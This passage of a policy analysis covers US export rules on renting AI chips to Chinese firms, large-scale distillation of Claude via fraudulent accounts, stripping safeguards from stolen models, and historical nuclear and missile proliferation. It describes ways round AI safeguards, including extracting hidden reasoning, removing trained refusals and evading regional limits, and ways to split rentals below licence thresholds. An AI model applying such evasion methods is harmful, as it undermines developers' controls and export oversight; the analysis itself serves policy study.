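The central provision is a worldwide requirement for a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips. It applies if the supplier knows that the chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" (the sum of the TPP of all the chips concerned) to companies that are based in Macau or a D:5 country or have an ultimate parent there. BIS will review applications case by case.

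The rule covers rental by regulating the hardware. If a data centre that already has its chips starts renting more than the threshold amount to Chinese companies, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, even though the chips don't move. The owner or operator then needs a licence, even if it had no part in importing the chips. Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn their customers about this requirement in advance.

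The rule does not cover data centres in the United States. National Law Review explains that chips installed there have not been exported, so a Chinese company could still rent them without triggering the new requirement.

The rule exempts one use, "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content for online shops and social media companies. BIS considers them less dangerous. The exemption covers only computing power used exclusively for these systems, and the supplier must report the arrangement. A system that generates text, images, video or software does not qualify. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that the rule's preamble conflicts with the exemption, because it suggests that operators serving recommender systems will also need a licence after 90 days.

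That 90-day period applies to data centres that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to covered companies. These data centres must obtain a licence by about February 17, 2027 to continue, or "face future export restrictions". BIS did not define "significant volume", though A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests it probably means more than 12 million TPP. WilmerHale adds that BIS did not identify which prohibition an operator would break by continuing without a licence. The main threat seems to be that BIS would stop the operator from getting more chips.

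BIS used the same rule to tighten controls on foreign factories that make advanced chips for outside designers, because a Chinese company could otherwise design its own chip and have it made abroad. BIS also rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

### What fits below the threshold

TPP multiplies the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives just under 758, so an operator can rent out 757 H100s without crossing the threshold. National Law Review makes the same calculation for newer chips:

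| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

A customer with 757 H100s could train a model with 70 billion parameters (learned numbers) on 2 trillion tokens (word fragments) in roughly a month. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations for each parameter per token, or about 8.4 × 10²³ operations for this model. Each chip performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training. If a training run achieves 40% of that, the whole group performs about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. The threshold limits capacity but not time, so the customer could run the chips for a year and do about eleven times as much computation.

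That is far less than leading developers use for their largest models, but it would be enough to adapt an existing model to a new purpose or to run many copies of one. The 757 chips would fill 94 standard eight-chip servers, each with enough memory for a model of several hundred billion parameters.

A customer could get much more computing power by splitting its demand among several operators. The threshold applies to the total that all covered companies receive from one data centre or from a group of "linked" ones, so ten Chinese tenants with 100 H100s each would put an operator over it. Linked data centres are sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole, including over digital connections. An operator therefore cannot avoid the rule by dividing one large cluster among several buildings. But a Chinese company that rents 700 H100s from each of three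 unrelated operators appears to stay below the threshold with each, because BIS does not add up the customer's total.

A hundred rentals of 757 chips would provide about 76,000 H100s, or more than a tenth of the computing power that Epoch estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. The scattered chips would be less useful than one cluster of that size. Chips training the same model have to exchange data constantly, which is slow between distant sites, and a customer that connected the sites itself might turn them into linked data centres. Running finished models is much easier to divide between sites.

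The older 50% test makes splitting harder because it depends on the customer's share of a data centre, not the amount of computing power. A Chinese company using 700 of the 1,000 H100s at a small site is below the new threshold but is still the site's primary user. To avoid both tests, it would have to use no more than half of each data centre and no more than 757 H100s. BIS can also notify an individual supplier that a particular shipment needs a licence, but it would first have to find out about the arrangement.

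In early November, before BIS released the rule, Nvidia told data-centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*. That split would roughly satisfy the older test but not the new one. At a data centre with 10,000 H100s, a 49% Chinese share would be 4,900 chips, more than six times the threshold.

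### A reseller with a Chinese customer

Suppose a locally owned data centre in Malaysia orders 1,000 H100s and plans to rent them all to a Malaysian reseller whose only customer is a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese AI company. The chips' combined TPP of about 15.8 million is above the threshold, and the subsidiary counts as Chinese because of its parent. The control still applies despite the reseller because it covers access provided through an intermediary (National Law Review, 2026). A supplier that knows about the arrangement therefore needs a licence.

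It is harder to determine whether the supplier would know. "Knowledge" in American export law includes awareness of a high probability, and BIS expects suppliers to obtain the data centre's own customer checks. Those checks must cover whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. Here the data centre's only customer is the Malaysian-owned reseller, so the data centre could truthfully report that it had found no Chinese ownership. The prohibition therefore extends further down the chain than the ownership check BIS describes.

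The supplier still could not ignore other warning signs, such as a small reseller with no obvious use for 1,000 chips. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. According to Katten, opaque reseller arrangements can trigger the licence requirement. It advises operators to use contracts that prohibit resale to restricted customers and reserve the right to audit customers and suspend service.

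Detection is harder still if the reseller trains the model itself and sends only the weights to China, because the operator's logs would then show only Malaysian engineers at work. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the preamble as covering a non-Chinese customer that trains models for a D:5 company, helps train them or provides models to the company. The same wording could cover a software company that rents a large cluster for its own product and happens to sell that product to a Chinese-owned firm.

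### Licences for particular countries

In this example BIS would get a second chance to stop the transfer, because the chips are going to Malaysia. Since November 19 suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, no matter who will use them. BIS says these countries pose a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". It will judge each application individually, based partly on how well the country enforces its own export controls and how closely it cooperates with American investigators. The same order from a German data centre would need no country licence, so BIS would depend on the supplier's checks.

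Buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the country licence if the supplier files monthly reports on what it has shipped and to whom, but the data-centre control still applies to them. For example, an American cloud company in Malaysia can import chips without a country licence but needs permission to rent more than the threshold amount of computing power to Chinese customers.

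A rule that BIS published in July 2026 sets separate terms for the United Arab Emirates. Chips going there need a licence unless the transaction involves only companies that the American government has approved in advance. BIS reviews licence applications with a presumption of approval, which is more generous than the case-by-case review for the other five countries. The worldwide data-centre control still applies in the Emirates.

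### Objections and replies

China's Foreign Ministry accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security and misusing export controls, according to The Thaiger's *Thailand among five countries facing new US AI chip restrictions*. The Commerce Ministry warned of damage to trade rules and semiconductor supply chains, and indicated that China might retaliate. BIS describes the rule as a "logical extension" of existing controls because BIS already required a licence to sell the same chips to the same companies. This fairly answers the charge that remote access is a new pretext, but it will not persuade a government that rejects the original controls.

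Malaysia and Singapore have publicly emphasised enforcement. Both said they were investigating whether companies had sent servers or chips through Malaysia to undeclared destinations, The Korea Times reports. Shortly before the rule's release, Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). Both governments have an incentive to cooperate because BIS has threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion.

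Local operators in the five countries nevertheless have reason to complain. A Malaysian company must apply and wait for a licence to import chips that an American competitor in Malaysia can import without one. This gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage. The best justification is that American authorities can more easily investigate and punish a company with an American parent, but that does not make the local company any more likely to break the rules.

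The trade association for American chipmakers objected that the earlier AI Diffusion Rule would impose a worldwide licensing system and national quotas on mainstream products, regardless of how customers used them or how large their clusters were (SIA, 2025). The new rule addresses much of this complaint. It has no national quotas, and in most countries a data centre with no covered customers can buy chips much as before.

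On the other hand, the new threshold is less than half the 26.9 million TPP that a customer could have received each year without a licence under the AI Diffusion Rule, a figure from Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The two numbers measure different things, since the old allowance limited annual shipments to any single buyer, while the new threshold limits the capacity that a data centre provides to companies from particular countries. A supplier could count its own shipments, but it now has to rely on the data centre to find out who is using the chips.

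The most serious legal objection is that BIS may lack the authority for parts of the rule. WilmerHale argues that BIS appears to be regulating a service provided by foreigners, although Congress has not passed the bill that would have given it that power. BIS can answer that it is regulating the use of American hardware, which it has long done. This answer is stronger for new shipments, where a supplier is exporting chips in the ordinary sense, than for a data centre that imported its chips lawfully years ago and has only changed its customers.

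## Copied models: theft, distillation and open release

The November 2026 rule limits who can train models on American chips, but it does much less to restrict models that already exist. A trained model is a file. One with 70 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, takes up about 140 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive.

Every copy of a model adds another holder, unlike the sale of a chip, which only changes who has it. A developer that regrets publishing a model can take down its own download page, but it cannot delete the copies on other people's computers.

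Outsiders can steal a closed model's weights or distill the model, and a developer can also publish its model's weights. The recipient gets something different in each case.

### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets every ability the model had on the day of the theft. The thief can run it on suitable hardware without the developer knowing, and can train it further for a new purpose. But the weights do not include the training data or training code, and the thief's engineers do not learn from them how to build the next version. A stolen copy therefore falls behind newer models unless the thief can improve it or steal again.

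A thief may also take the weights from a foreign data centre that hosts the model for its developer, and such a theft counts as onward transfer. One aim of the American government's January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule was to set security conditions for storing advanced models in places with a heightened risk of diversion, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*.

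The main public allegations against Chinese AI companies in 2026 concern fraudulent accounts, not stolen weights. A thief may still have to learn how stolen technology is built, as a smaller case involving Russian hackers illustrates. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group, apparently linked to Russian state espionage, that used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in its operations. The group stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days reverse-engineering the system to work out its design, parts and suppliers.

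A state that steals a model's weights has good reason to keep them to itself, because selling or publishing them would expose the theft and give its rivals the same model. A thief who wants money has an incentive to sell them.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model, the teacher, many questions and trains its own model, the student, on the answers. The term originally referred only to training the student to match the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible output. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who builds open models, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that outsiders cannot do this with a commercial model. If the teacher assigns a 97% probability to "Paris" and 2% to "Lyon", a customer sees only the word "Paris".

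A teacher model can also grade the student model's attempts, clean its training data or write practice problems. Reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before it answers, are especially valuable because a student trained on them can learn those steps as well as the answer. Anthropic gives customers a summary of Claude's reasoning rather than the full trace, partly to make copying harder.

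Distillation can improve the student model at some tasks, but it does not give the student's developer the teacher's weights. The developer still needs a capable model to start from, chips to train it on, and engineers who can combine the new data with the old. Lambert notes that researchers have often seen training on a teacher's outputs make the student worse.

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) claims that they generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories allegedly used proxy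 services that resell access from large pools of accounts.

In June Anthropic made a similar accusation against the Qwen laboratory of Alibaba, this time in a letter to American senators. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reports nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June. By September Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese companies and had raised its figures considerably:

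| Company | Period counted in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |
| SenseTime and MiniMax | No period given | No count given |

These figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February total. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than the total Anthropic had reported for it in February. Some of the apparent growth may come from better detection. The companies also did not use every exchange for training. Alibaba, for example, allegedly used Claude to help build its own development tools.

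Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had collected them through intermediary services. MiniMax allegedly set up its own proxy service through a shell company, apparently to collect such conversations. A vendor can sell the same transcript to any number of laboratories, and banning the account that produced it does not prevent those sales.

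Anthropic competes with all of these companies and has consistently supported the chip controls that its findings seem to justify. It identified the laboratories partly from network addresses and account data, which outsiders cannot check. OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, but they also compete with the Chinese laboratories. However, the three American companies are rivals of one another, so their broad agreement makes it likely that large-scale distillation took place. Anthropic's counts of the exchanges are more reliable than its claims about what they achieved, because it can observe its own traffic but can only infer what happened in another company's training runs.

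Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, published in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Alibaba had not responded by then. Chen and Zhang quoted Tian Feng, who called the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said that distillation was common throughout the industry. Tian formerly headed a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

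Tian is right that distillation is common. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert says that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese open-weight models, so capabilities also pass from China to the United States. He also quotes Elon Musk's court testimony that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's technology. Lambert objects to the Chinese campaigns because some laboratories used false identities or extracted information the developer meant to hide. He would call this abuse or jailbreaking, to avoid discrediting distillation in general.

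### Open release

Leading American developers mostly keep their best models closed, while many Chinese developers publish theirs. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot among those that do. Meta, Google and Nvidia also publish weights, but according to the same analysis, their open models trail the Chinese ones on coding and other benchmarks.

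Chinese AI models have spread quickly. War on the Rocks' *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026) reports that their share of global AI workloads rose from 1% in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025. Alibaba's Qwen models have been downloaded more than 700 million times, though one company can download the same model many times, so this is not a count of users.

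Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets the same file a thief would, but legally and often with instructions. The user can run it privately and adapt it without the risk of losing an account. The developer often keeps the training data, the code and the expertise needed to build a successor. Users who want newer versions also depend on the developer continuing to publish them.

A developer that publishes its own model makes a first transfer to everyone at once. A user who adapts the model and passes on the new version makes an onward transfer, even if the licence allows it. Publication is also an onward transfer when the developer releases something it obtained from another supplier, as can happen with distillation.

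### Lost safeguards

The developer of a closed model trains it to refuse certain requests and adds safeguards to the service around it, such as filters that screen conversations and staff who investigate suspicious accounts. Someone who steals the model gets only the trained refusals, not the service's safeguards, and can remove those refusals with further training. A model distilled from the closed model's answers might learn some of its refusals, but the distilled model's developer can leave them out of the training data.

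A developer cannot review conversations or close accounts when someone runs a copied model independently, and these controls matter even when the filters are imperfect. In May 2026 Anthropic banned a researcher's account for evading its regional restrictions. The researcher had used the account to build a collection of venom toxins and a system for optimising them. The project's stated purpose was medical, though Anthropic thought it could also help produce incapacitating agents. The biological filter had let most of the work through because it mainly targets known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects. Anthropic could still review the conversations and ban the account, but nobody could have done either if the researcher had been running a downloaded model.

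Published Chinese models have shown weak safeguards in American government tests. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has released five reports on such models since January 2025. Just Security (2026) reports that in one set of tests, a DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. This establishes that weak safeguards are a problem in published models, but not that distillation caused them, since DeepSeek might have trained its models to refuse very little anyway.

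Weak safeguards in one country's models could also affect what developers release elsewhere. Wildeford and Bearman point out in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* that several AI companies judge a release by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what is already available. If a capable Chinese model with few safeguards is already online, an American company can more easily argue that releasing its own riskier model would add little danger.

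### Does distillation spread American capability to everyone?

Anthropic warns that if laboratories publish the models they have distilled, dangerous capabilities will spread beyond any government's control. This would be an onward transfer of restricted American capability only if several conditions hold.

The first condition is that the developer restricts the capability. The Chinese campaigns targeted models on general sale in many countries, so "restricted" here means unavailable in China and subject to Anthropic's rules on use. By September Anthropic had not seen any attempt to distil its Mythos models, which it does not offer to the general public.

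The laboratories must also have collected enough of Claude's outputs to train on, which is the best-supported part of the argument.

Training on those outputs must then have given the student model a substantial part of Claude's ability. Lambert doubts that distillation was crucial to the Chinese laboratories' progress. In February he judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges had a negligible effect at most. He estimated that Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges totalled roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. His own team had fine-tuned Olmo 3, an American open model, on a data set of 20 billion tokens. He therefore accepted that the larger campaigns could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training.

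Lambert's main technical argument concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and adjusts itself according to how well each attempt scores. The attempts must come from the model in training, so transcripts from Claude cannot replace them. A laboratory has to generate them on its own chips, which accounts for most of the computation. Lambert adds that Chinese laboratories have published open research showing excellent reinforcement-learning systems of their own.

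Anthropic's September report weakens Lambert's case somewhat. Applying his assumption to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges gives 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, about ten times his estimate for the earlier campaigns. Alibaba also allegedly used Claude to help develop reinforcement learning environments, and Zhipu used it to write tasks and judge answers. A teacher model can therefore save a laboratory much of the other work involved in reinforcement learning, even if it cannot supply the attempts. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the laboratories had collected.

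But Lambert also warned that token counts are a crude measure of benefit, and Anthropic cannot compare a Qwen model trained on Claude's outputs with the same model trained without them. Wildeford and Bearman, who want the American government to penalise the laboratories, concede that the size of the effect is unclear and disputed.

For distillation to spread the technology through open release, the laboratory must also publish the model it trained on the copied outputs. Many Chinese laboratories publish models, but a company can release one and keep another, so the evidence must link a particular distillation campaign to a particular release. Anthropic's most specific claim is that Alibaba's campaign fed into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

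Finally, the public must have had no other way to get the same ability. Without distillation, Alibaba would presumably still have published a model, but a weaker or later one. Other open models would also have been available, though these trail the best closed ones. Distillation is therefore responsible only for the ability the public gained beyond what these models would have provided, or gained sooner.

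Distillation followed by open release has probably made some freely available models better at coding and reasoning, or made them available sooner. The evidence falls well short of showing that it gives everyone the capabilities of a leading American model.

Anthropic argues that chip controls also limit distillation, because distilling on a large scale requires advanced chips. Lambert sees distillation partly as a way around a chip shortage, because a laboratory can have someone else's model do work that would otherwise need its own chips. He thinks it is much easier to get access to a forbidden model than to smuggle and install tens of thousands of GPUs. Both views can be right, since the student model needs chips for training, but using the teacher model's answers reduces the number required.

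### The case for a measured response

*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, Institute for Law and AI, 2026) argues that calling distillation theft leads to bad policy. A distiller does not take the weights or the source code. Copyright is a poor basis for a claim because an AI system cannot be an author, and developers have not alleged patent infringement. Trade-secret law also fits poorly because the model gives its ordinary answers to anyone with an account.

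Sokhansanj would instead target the deception used to gain access. If a company bans a distiller and the distiller returns under a false identity, American computer-fraud law might apply. He wants the government to help AI companies share information about fraudulent accounts, and CAISI to study whether distillation increases dangerous capabilities. He opposes new property rights in a model's outputs because they would help large companies keep out legitimate competitors. Lambert similarly worries that legislation could make Chinese open-weight models too risky to use, since Western academics and small companies have no immediate replacement.

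Some of the facts behind Sokhansanj's July article have changed. He cited DeepSeek's small number of exchanges as a sign that its conduct might have been ordinary, but Anthropic has since reported far more. He also wrote that there was no evidence of distillers obtaining complete hidden reasoning, and that such evidence would change the legal case. In September Anthropic alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had induced Claude to reproduce reasoning that the service normally hides. This strengthens the argument for treating some campaigns as trade-secret theft, but it also supports his advice to focus on how distillers gain access.

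The early evidence on remedies is mixed. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to distil the hacking-related abilities of its Fable model but gave up because of the model's safeguards. Zhipu then turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's leading model, whose protections it considered weaker. One company's defences can therefore push a distiller towards another company. Sanctions might reach further, and Just Security proposes starting with the Entity List and moving to full blocking sanctions if the campaigns continue. But BIS had already put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, and that evidently did not stop its distillation attempts.

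### Russian military developers

Published models are useful to Russia because sanctions restrict its access to foreign technology and it has no frontier models of its own. *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, released in February 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Russian developers adapt foreign models for military use and run them on tightly controlled internal systems. The models include Qwen from China, Meta's LLaMA from the United States, Mistral from France, and YOLO, a family of object-recognition models. The analysis is based on Russian military journals, official statements and more than 150 Telegram channels and groups.

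Much of what CSIS writes about language models is a forecast. Russian assessments put the military's image and audio analysis at levels 6 to 9 on a nine-level technology readiness scale, but its text analysis only at levels 1 to 3. The armed forces had no certified text-analysis AI in operational use. CSIS found that Russian start-ups and research groups were choosing models such as Mistral, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek, and it expects the military to draw on them too.

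Wildeford and Bearman cite a CSIS analysis, published the same month, as evidence that Russian military developers adapt Chinese models for use in Ukraine. They conclude that Chinese models and smuggled chips form the "backbone" of Russia's military AI, and that distilling American models therefore strengthens Russia. CSIS itself focuses less on China. Its second report, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, again lists Western models alongside Chinese ones, and finds that China supplies less than 9% of the AI-enabling components in the systems it studied.

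Most of this is not onward transfer of American technology. When a Russian developer downloads LLaMA, Meta supplies an American model directly through open release. Mistral's models come from France, and Qwen and DeepSeek come from China. A Chinese model trained on American chips still counts as Chinese supply, because the Russian user receives the model and not the computing power.

A Chinese model would carry American technology onward to the extent that its abilities came from distilling an American model. The dates do not support this for the Qwen models in the CSIS report, which was published in February. Anthropic's letter dated Alibaba's campaign from April 22 to June 5, according to Kundu, in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*. Earlier distillation may have contributed, especially to the models of DeepSeek, which American officials and companies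 have suspected of distillation since early 2025. The available evidence does not show how much distilled American capability reached the Russian military.

A clearer case of onward transfer to a Russian user involved access to a model rather than a copy of it. Anthropic says DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, including those of an IT operator working with data from a Russian government agency associated with the Defence Ministry. If this account is correct, DeepSeek obtained access to Claude by deception and passed that access on to someone who probably thought he was using a Chinese model. Moonshot allegedly did the same for a user Anthropic believes is affiliated with the Chinese military. Neither user received any weights, so Anthropic could end the access by closing the accounts.

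### The rise and end of the weights control

BIS created its control on closed model weights, ECCN 4E091, in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Mondaq, it covered unpublished weights of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Exporting or re-exporting these weights, or transferring them within a foreign country, required a licence unless an exception applied. A special foreign direct product rule extended the control to weights produced abroad.

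The threshold of 10²⁶ operations was high. The 757 H100s that an operator can now rent to Chinese companies without a licence would take more than ten years to reach it at 40% of their maximum speed. Reaching it in three months would take about 32,000 H100s. The control was therefore meant for the largest training runs. King & Spalding notes that it excluded smaller closed models and all open-weight models.

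Companies were supposed to comply from May 15, 2025, but two days earlier BIS began to rescind the rule and announced that its officials would not enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The control stayed in the regulations without effect until the November 2026 rule removed both ECCN 4E091 and its foreign direct product rule, as Holland & Knight explains.

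Even if fully enforced, the control would have done little to prevent the kinds of copying that cause most concern. Licensing does not stop theft, although the planned storage conditions might have made it harder. Distillation uses a model's answers, which the control did not cover. The control also did not apply to published weights, so a developer could avoid it by publishing the model's weights.

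ECCN 4E091 would have mattered most for deliberate transfers of closed weights. Suppose a Malaysian company lawfully trains a very large model on American chips for its own business and later sells a copy to a company in Brazil. Both the sale and any resale by the Brazilian buyer could have required an American licence. BIS can now control the training through the chips, but chip controls don't cover the sale because it moves no hardware. General restrictions on particular buyers and military uses may still apply, and the Commerce Department can try to intervene against an individual model, as it did with Anthropic's in June 2026. If none of these applies, the Brazilian company can pass the weights on without an American licence.

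## States that pass on technology they received

Governments also pass on restricted technology, and they can send enough equipment for a factory along with people who know how to run it. Second-tier supply means supply by a state that obtained the technology from others. The one prominent allegation of second-tier supply in AI is against a company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Nuclear and missile programmes have a much longer record of it.

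Braun and Chyba (2004), in *Proliferation Rings*, describe groups of developing countries that trade nuclear and missile technology among themselves, each filling gaps in the others' programmes. They call a supplier first-tier if it belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group or the Zangger Committee, two groups of nuclear exporting countries, and second-tier if it belongs to neither. The definition used here depends instead on where the supplier got the technology. A country outside both groups that sold a centrifuge it had invented would be a second-tier supplier to Braun and Chyba, but under the definition used here it would be making a first transfer. Pakistan and North Korea, the main suppliers in their account, meet both definitions.

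Braun and Chyba feared that members of these rings would learn to make everything they needed, which would leave export controls with little effect. They wrote less than a year after Libya renounced its nuclear programme and exposed much of the trade. They relied heavily on press reports and unnamed officials, and warned that the officials may have had their own agendas.

### Centrifuge designs from Europe to Pakistan

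A gas centrifuge spins uranium in gaseous form to concentrate the isotope that reactors and bombs use. Abdul Qadeer (A. Q.) Khan, who later led Pakistan's centrifuge programme, worked at a Dutch plant of the European enrichment company Urenco. In 1975 he took design information and lists of component suppliers to Pakistan, a first transfer made without Urenco's consent. The lists identified companies Pakistan could approach for parts it could not yet make.

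Khan's laboratory used the designs to build two centrifuges. The P-1 had aluminium tubes, and the P-2 had a steel rotor and about twice the capacity. Even with the stolen designs, Pakistan seems to have needed until 1985 or 1986 to produce highly enriched uranium, the kind used in weapons.

Pakistan had other suppliers too. According to Braun and Chyba, China reportedly gave it a complete design for an early nuclear warhead and, in the mid-1990s, 5,000 ring magnets for centrifuges. Smugglers brought in an entire West German plant for converting uranium powder into gas. Pakistan could therefore pass on technology from several countries, none of which controlled all of it.

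### Khan's customers

Khan's network supplied centrifuge technology to at least three countries. Braun and Chyba's account gives the main exchanges:

| Further recipient | What it received | What the supplier got |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | Two containers of surplus Pakistani centrifuge equipment, 1994–95 | $3 million |
| North Korea | Centrifuge blueprints and components, reportedly from 1998 | Technology for the Nodong missile |
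| Libya | A design for a nuclear weapon; authorities intercepted components for several thousand P-2 centrifuges on the way | About $100 million |

By 2003 Iran was planning to install more than 50,000 centrifuges at Natanz. When inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found traces of highly enriched uranium there, Iranian officials said the equipment had arrived contaminated. They were denying that Iran had made the uranium, but also admitting that it had bought the equipment from another country.

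In 2001, North Korean agents sought parts for about 4,000 centrifuges. They bought British-made aluminium tubes from a German company, with papers naming a Chinese aircraft manufacturer as the destination. Officials tracked the shipment and stopped it in Egypt. North Korea already had Pakistan's designs, but it needed a European supplier for the parts, so export controls could still block them.

The network offered Libya a nearly complete enrichment plant. A Malaysian firm made centrifuge components, a Turkish one bought motors and frequency converters, and shipment through Dubai disguised the destination. Former colleagues of Khan, who had worked as engineers for Urenco's suppliers, helped organise the work. In October 2003 authorities stopped a German-owned ship, the BBC China, in an Italian harbour and found the centrifuge components. They missed the Turkish parts, which were found only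 when the ship docked in Tripoli the following March.

Braun and Chyba cite reports that the weapon design found in Libya was based on one that China had tested and then given to Pakistan in the 1980s, which would make Libya at least the third holder. They also quote an analyst who called the plans "copies of copies of copies". Other copies could therefore be circulating even if every known customer gave up its programme. Investigators who find one copy of a weapon design, or of an AI model's weights, cannot tell from it how many others exist.

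It is still unclear how far the Pakistani state was responsible. The government denied the trade with North Korea until April 2004, when it published parts of a confession by Khan. Braun and Chyba think it would be surprising if Khan had made that deal without approval from above, since it involved a missile for Pakistan's own nuclear forces. They also note that centrifuge cooperation with other countries continued under three Pakistani governments. But they accept that there are objections both to the theory that the government was deeply involved and to the theory that Khan acted alone. The answer affects what an outside power can do, because pressure on a government works only if it controls the people who have the designs.

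### Soviet missiles, North Korean exports

North Korea's missile industry grew out of a small onward transfer. In the late 1970s, the country bought several Scud-B missiles from Egypt, which had received them from the Soviet Union. North Korean engineers worked out how to build them and then developed their own missiles, including the Nodong, which could carry a payload the size of a nuclear warhead at least 1,000 kilometres.

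Pakistan tested its version of the Nodong, the Ghauri-1, in April 1998. Iran completed tests of its version, the Shahab-3, in July 2003. According to Israeli sources cited by Braun and Chyba, North Korea supplied engines for the Shahab-3 and helped solve manufacturing problems in return for Iranian help with uranium enrichment. If so, Iran passed on some of what it had learned from Pakistan, but Braun and Chyba treat this exchange as unproven.

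North Korea also sold missiles to Iraq, Libya, Syria, Yemen and Egypt, so Egypt became a customer of the country it had once supplied. North Korea had started with several second-hand Scuds and built an industry with at least seven foreign customers. But the process was slow, and the Soviet Union had already dissolved by the Ghauri's first test, about twenty years after North Korea bought the Scuds from Egypt.

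These sales did not violate any international agreement. North Korea and its customers were outside the Missile Technology Control Regime.

### Iranian drones

Iran has since become a supplier. It provided attack drones to Russia, which then began to produce them at home. To the extent that the design was Iranian, this was a first transfer. Onward transfer will begin if Russia supplies the drones, or the means to make them, to anyone else. Russian production has already weakened Iran's control, because Iran can no longer limit the number of drones by refusing to ship more.

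The drones Iran sent to Russia probably contained some foreign parts. Former officials cited in *U.S. Intelligence Shows China Taking a More Active Role in Iran War* (2026) say that Iran relies on China for missile and drone parts. Any Chinese parts in those drones reached Russia through Iran.

The same press account offers some evidence of Russian restraint. During the 2026 war between Iran and the United States, Russia sent Iran food, non-lethal military supplies and satellite imagery, but it appeared to have ruled out offensive or defensive military equipment for fear of provoking Washington. Arming Iran during that war would have been unusually risky, and Russia might behave differently towards a buyer that was not at war with the United States.

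### Why states pass technology on

Money explains much of the Libyan business but less of the North Korean exchange. Pakistan was short of hard currency and apparently paid North Korea in centrifuge technology for a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead deep into India. North Korea had agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium programme, and centrifuges offered it another route to a bomb.

American policy had made such a weapon harder for Pakistan to get. In October 1990 the United States cut off most military aid under a law that required the president to certify that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device. The cut stopped a delivery of F-16 aircraft, which Pakistan could have modified to carry nuclear weapons. Pakistan had also agreed to buy 34 M-11 missiles from China, but the United States was pressing China to observe the limits on missile exports, and Pakistan then turned to North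 Korea.

Denying Pakistan one kind of technology may therefore have encouraged it to trade away another. Braun and Chyba present this only as a possible motive. The M-11 had a range of only 300 kilometres, so Pakistan might have wanted the Nodong even if China had delivered everything on order.

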